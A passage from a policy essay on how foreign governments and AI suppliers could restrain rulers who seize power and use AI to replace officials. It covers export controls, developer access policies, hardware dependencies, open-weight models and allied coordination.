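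## Rulers of countries that lead in AI and of countries that import it

Other states' ability to restrain a ruler who relies on AI depends on where he gets it. Suppose two elected presidents close their legislatures. One governs a middle-income country whose ministries and police rent AI from American companies. The other governs the United States. Both plan to use AI to replace officials and officers who might disobey them.

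### A ruler who rents his AI

When the president of an importing country replaces his supporters with AI, he depends on the cooperation of foreign companies. He could pay or threaten his officials because they lived in the country, but he has no such control over the companies that supply the AI.

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models on computers they control and let customers use them over the internet, so they can close a foreign ruler's accounts. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can shut down software he runs on their machines. Chip companies can refuse new orders. The governments of the countries where these companies operate can order them to take these steps.

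Such an order can take effect within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order concerned a way round Fable's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied, disabling both models for every customer, including Americans. Its other models stayed available throughout. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government lifted it less than three weeks later (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026).

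The order was unrelated to a coup, but few sanctions have worked as quickly. ECOWAS took four days to announce its main response to the coup in Niger, whereas a ruler who rented the AI that ran his police could lose access to it on the first evening after taking power.

A ruler who imports AI might not mind losing access to it while he still had his police. The loss would hurt most after he had dismissed them and before he owned the machines to replace them. A careful ruler would shorten that period by buying chips and copying models before he seized power.

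| What he relies on | Who could withdraw it | When it would affect him | What he could fall back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that a foreign developer runs | The developer or its government | Within hours | Open-weight models on his own computers |
| Computing power rented abroad | The cloud company, its government or the host country | Hours to days | Chips inside his country |
| New chips | Chip companies or their governments | Months to years | Installed chips, until they fail |
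| Parts and updates for robots | Manufacturers or their governments | Weeks to months | Stocks, and parts from broken robots |

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers. Anyone with a copy can run it without contacting the developer again. Installed chips also keep working. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contained no "kill switch", although some members of Congress wanted new chips to report their location. With enough chips and a good open-weight model, the president would have a worse system and lose future improvements, but he could keep it running.

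### American export controls in late 2026

American export controls also cover advanced chips that other countries make with American technology. Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. Those companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere.

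The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts that too. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from those countries. Data centres that already do so have until mid-February 2027 to get one. Exporters also need a licence to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company. The bureau may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them, which makes it riskier to be a third-party supplier.

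The controls can apply to chips long after their sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre may need American authorisation for chips it has already installed if it starts renting them to a restricted company. This matters much less to a ruler who has the chips on his own territory and does not expect to get more than to a data centre in Malaysia that wants to buy more.

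The US government designed the rule mainly to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, so its threshold is high for a small country. The threshold corresponds to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That would fill about 93 eight-chip servers. If each server could handle 100 tasks at once, a figure chosen only for illustration, together they could do the work of more than 9,000 clerks. Even a ruler under an arms embargo could replace a good part of a small civil service while staying below the threshold.

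Most rulers who seize power would not already be under an arms embargo. The list of embargoed countries in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes Afghanistan, Belarus and Myanmar, but not Burkina Faso, Gabon, Guinea, Mali or Niger, where soldiers have taken power since 2020. The United States could add a country after a coup but is not required to, and its aid law does not cover AI chips.

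The controls may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to say that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, and had supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority. The November rule also cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide and was never enforced. The cancellation removed a specific control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The order to Anthropic in June shows that the government can still act against a particular model.

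### The developers' own lists

AI companies also decide for themselves which countries to serve. Anthropic does not serve Russia, China, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela, Afghanistan or Myanmar, among others, according to 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026). Its policy excludes companies with headquarters or majority owners in those countries, even if their staff work elsewhere. The current wording took effect on 12 November, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic called it a clarification. Eight days later OpenAI began to screen outside services that connect users directly to its models, which a banned customer might otherwise use to reach those models.

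The companies do not agree on whom to exclude. OpenAI lists Afghanistan as a country where customers can use its API, although the Taliban govern it and the United States embargoes arms to it. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic attributes its exclusions to legal, regulatory and security risks. Neither company has announced a rule that a coup would trigger. A ruler who had just closed his parliament would probably remain a customer unless a government or public pressure forced the companies to act.

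### Would suppliers refuse the importing ruler?

The suppliers would lose little revenue by refusing him, because a middle-income country makes up a tiny part of their sales. The United States could also cut off the best American models and the most advanced chips by itself, even if it and the EU still disagreed about sanctions.

But American policy gives officials reasons not to cut off a country's AI after a coup. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November rule, also committed the United States to promoting the use of American technology around the world. Officials who want other countries to rely on American AI will hesitate to show customers that they can switch it off, and may fear that China will supply the country instead. A full cut-off would also affect hospitals,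 schools and companies that had nothing to do with the coup.

If developers closed only the accounts of the police, the army and the president's office, they would avoid some of that harm. But the president could then send his requests through a company that still had access, and developers would have to detect this from what the company was asking the AI to do.

Refusing AI services to a usurper is thus inexpensive and technically easy, but no one has made it a stated policy. Governments could announce in advance that they would suspend AI services to state bodies after an illegal seizure of power. A plotter who depended on those services would have to prepare substitutes before acting, which would delay him and might reveal his plans.

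### A ruler who controls the AI companies

An American president who seized power would face none of these obstacles. The leading developers, their staff and many of their data centres are under American jurisdiction. Anthropic obeyed the June order although it thought the government was wrong. The president could use the same powers against foreign governments that objected to his coup. Foreigners could not close his accounts, though employees and judges might resist him.

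Other countries could still threaten the supply of hardware. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note labelled as work in progress, considers a government-led project that builds AGI before anyone else. It suggests that other countries might keep the balance of power by credibly threatening to go to war or withhold essential chipmaking parts unless they get access to the model's weights. The threat to withhold parts would be weaker if the project were a consortium that included the whole chip supply chain.

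The note does not cover removing a usurper. That is a much larger demand than sharing a model, because he would lose his lead by sharing but could lose his freedom by leaving office. The threat would also take longer to carry out than to make, since he could keep using the chips he already had while his AI improved.

| What others hold | Who holds it | What it would cost them to use |
|---|---|---|
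| Machines for printing advanced chips | The Netherlands | ASML's American sales, and perhaps the American parts it needs |
| Advanced chip manufacturing | Taiwan | Its largest customers, and possibly American protection against China |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Sales of one of its main exports, and possibly its alliance with the United States |
| Export markets | The EU, Canada, Mexico, Japan and others | Higher prices and lost exports when the United States retaliates |
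| American government debt | Japan, Britain, China and many private investors | Losses on the debt they still hold |

Hardware is potentially the strongest source of foreign leverage, because the United States cannot yet replace what it imports. But ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so an embargo could stop ASML's own production. TSMC has begun to make advanced chips in Arizona, where a president could seize the plants, though they would need materials and expertise from abroad. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence, and would have to risk that protection over a constitutional dispute in Washington.

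The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows it to answer economic pressure with tariffs, limits on services and investment, or exclusion from public contracts. A qualified majority of member states can approve its use, whereas ordinary EU sanctions need unanimity. But the procedure can take around half a year, and it covers only pressure on the EU or its members. A coup in the United States would not qualify by itself, but it might if the new ruler threatened to cut off Europe's access to AI unless European governments accepted him.

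The EU came close to testing its Anti-Coercion Instrument in January 2026, when President Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his claim to Greenland. France called for its use, and Trump dropped the threat within days, though falling share prices and other factors may also have influenced him. The episode suggests that European governments will consider retaliating when their own territory is under pressure, but it is weak evidence that they would retaliate over who governs the United States.

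Foreign countries would gain less leverage over an American president by selling US government debt than the size of their holdings suggests. Foreigners held about $9 trillion of it at the end of 2025, and Japan alone held more than $1 trillion. If heavy selling pushed prices down by 10 per cent, Japan would lose more than $100 billion on what it still held. The Federal Reserve could also buy the bonds to steady the price. Much of the debt is in accounts at American institutions, so the president could freeze it, as Biden did with Afghanistan's reserves.

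The United States could cut Iranian and Russian banks off from dollar payments because those payments settle in New York. No other state could do the same to the United States. Other countries could move their trade into euros or yuan, but that would take years and would hurt them first.

### If the ruler were in China

Foreigners would find it hard to accuse someone who seized power in China of a coup, since the country has no competitive elections and the Communist Party chooses its leaders in private. In March 2018 China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay in office. The White House called this a matter for China to decide.

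Foreign governments have also used up some of their leverage over China, which already cannot buy ASML's best machines or Nvidia's best chips. The governments that withhold them can offer to relax the restrictions but can no longer threaten to impose them. Their remaining leverage is mainly over China's access to foreign customers and imported oil. China's exports exceeded its imports by more than $1 trillion in 2025, so a joint refusal to buy from it would be a severe sanction.

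Such a refusal would also be very expensive, because China accounts for nearly a third of the world's manufacturing. It also refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. When China restricted exports of them in 2025, some car plants in America and Europe stopped work. At the end of October the United States agreed to suspend a month-old extension of its own export restrictions in return for China suspending a further set of its restrictions. China won that concession in a trade dispute, and its ruler would have more reason to restrict rare earths if his position were at stake.

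### Countries that cannot do without the leader's AI

Dependence on AI could also make foreign governments more willing to accept a usurper in the United States. In his Asterisk essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht argues that the 193 countries without a leading AI developer could fall lastingly behind those that have one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos model only to selected organisations in the United States, and the American government objected when the company wanted to widen access. By late May a few American firms had a two-month head start. Leicht thinks advantages like this could compound as AI speeds up research and production.

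He advises "middle powers", rich countries without frontier AI, to secure access to it by making themselves useful. They could host American data centres in exchange for guaranteed use of the models, or specialise in things the AI industry needs, such as chipmaking machines, memory and precision manufacturing. He accepts that this means deep technological dependence and some political submission.

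Leicht's advice affects how countries could respond to a coup, though he does not discuss coups. A government whose hospitals, tax office and armed forces ran on American models would have much to lose by refusing to deal with a new ruler in Washington. The ruler would not have to make public threats, because ministers would know what had happened to Fable's users in June. A data-centre agreement could also protect a usurper in a country that imports AI. Leicht expects the United States to be reluctant to break such a deal because it would lose computing power it had already paid for, and a president who inherited the deal after a coup would benefit from that reluctance.

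After the June order, allied governments worried about their dependence on American technology. Dex Hunter-Torricke of the Center for Tomorrow, quoted in the Grenada Chronicle, thought America's allies were realising that they were "far too vulnerable" to its technology industry. President Emmanuel Macron urged democracies to cooperate on AI.

The most expensive remedy is for importing countries to build their own model. In an interview with Tom Reed that month, Leicht said a group of allied democracies might need $500 billion over four years. He expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The allies would need about three million of Nvidia's advanced chips and, at first, probably American coding tools. The United States could refuse to supply either, or retaliate with tariffs or by withholding intelligence. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.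 Starting it after a coup would be harder still, because the allies' main supplier would then be the ruler they were trying to guard against.

### Rival suppliers and open models

All of this assumes that the best American models are hard to replace. If Chinese models or open-weight ones were nearly as good, countries could leave an American supplier without losing much. Chinese companies were still publishing strong open-weight models in the autumn of 2026.

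Leicht doubts that countries can count on this. Training costs are rising faster than the followers can raise money and obtain chips, and he sees signs that Chinese firms are moving away from open publication. He adds that in hacking or financial trading AI systems compete directly with each other, so a model that was good enough last year may lose to a newer one. He concedes in the interview that a short lead matters less in other fields. If a new material takes two years to reach the market, finding it a few months earlier may not change much.

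An old open-weight model would probably be good enough to process tax returns or sort reports from informers. A ruler who imports AI would mostly use it against his own citizens, few of whom would have anything better, so he could manage with a model that would be useless against a foreign intelligence service. Good open models would therefore weaken foreign leverage over him. They would also weaken an American president's hold over other countries, whose ministries could keep running if he cut off their access to American models. Their armed forces and cyber defences would find it harder to do without those models.

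Countries that turned to China for AI would replace one supplier's possible veto with another's. They would gain most if both suppliers stayed in business and neither could be sure of keeping them as customers.

### Would governments hold out together?

One government's refusal would have little effect on the American president, so each ally would have to guess what the others would do. Suppose there are ten allies and refusal works only if at least eight of them join in. Refusing costs each ally 1 per cent of its output, and each values success at 10 per cent of its output. An ally's choice decides the outcome only when exactly seven of the other nine refuse, so it gains by refusing only if the chance of that is more than one in ten. If each of the nine refuses independently with probability q, the chance is 36q⁷(1 − q)².

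| Chance that each other ally refuses | Chance that one ally's choice decides the outcome | What that ally gains most from |
|---:|---:|---|
| 50% | 7% | Dealing with the ruler, since refusal will probably fail |
| 80% | 30% | Refusing |
| 95% | 6% | Dealing with him, since the others will probably succeed without it |

With these invented numbers, a coalition can fall apart because its members have too little confidence in each other or too much. Binding commitments would help, because each ally would then know that its own defection could release the others from their commitments.

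Refusing the importing president might cost each ally only 0.01 per cent of its output. If the allies valued success against him as much as success against the ruler of a leading country, a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the outcome would be enough to justify refusing. But they probably care less about a distant country, and if they valued success at only 0.1 per cent of output, they would again need a one-in-ten chance.

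Governments have rarely kept up measures against powerful rulers they considered illegitimate when doing so hurt their own interests. The United States refused to recognise the Soviet government for 16 years after the 1917 revolution, but American companies traded with it and helped build its factories. Britain recognised it in 1924. After General Pervez Musharraf seized power in Pakistan in 1999, the United States cut aid. It lifted the restrictions after the attacks of September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and gave his government more than $10 billion over the following years.

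The foreign response to China after its army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989 is the closest precedent for sanctioning a large economy over how its rulers keep power. Western governments stopped arms sales, and the World Bank postponed new loans. Japan also suspended lending but resumed it the following year. In 1993 President Clinton made low American tariffs on Chinese goods conditional on progress in human rights. He dropped the condition in 1994, although there had been little progress, at a time when American businesses feared losing the Chinese market.

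The American arms embargo on China is still in force, and it is why the November 2026 chip rule treats China as a restricted country. It cost the United States little for three decades, which probably helped it survive. The measures an American usurper would have to fear, such as an end to chip exports to the United States or to trade with it, would cost other countries a great deal from the first day.
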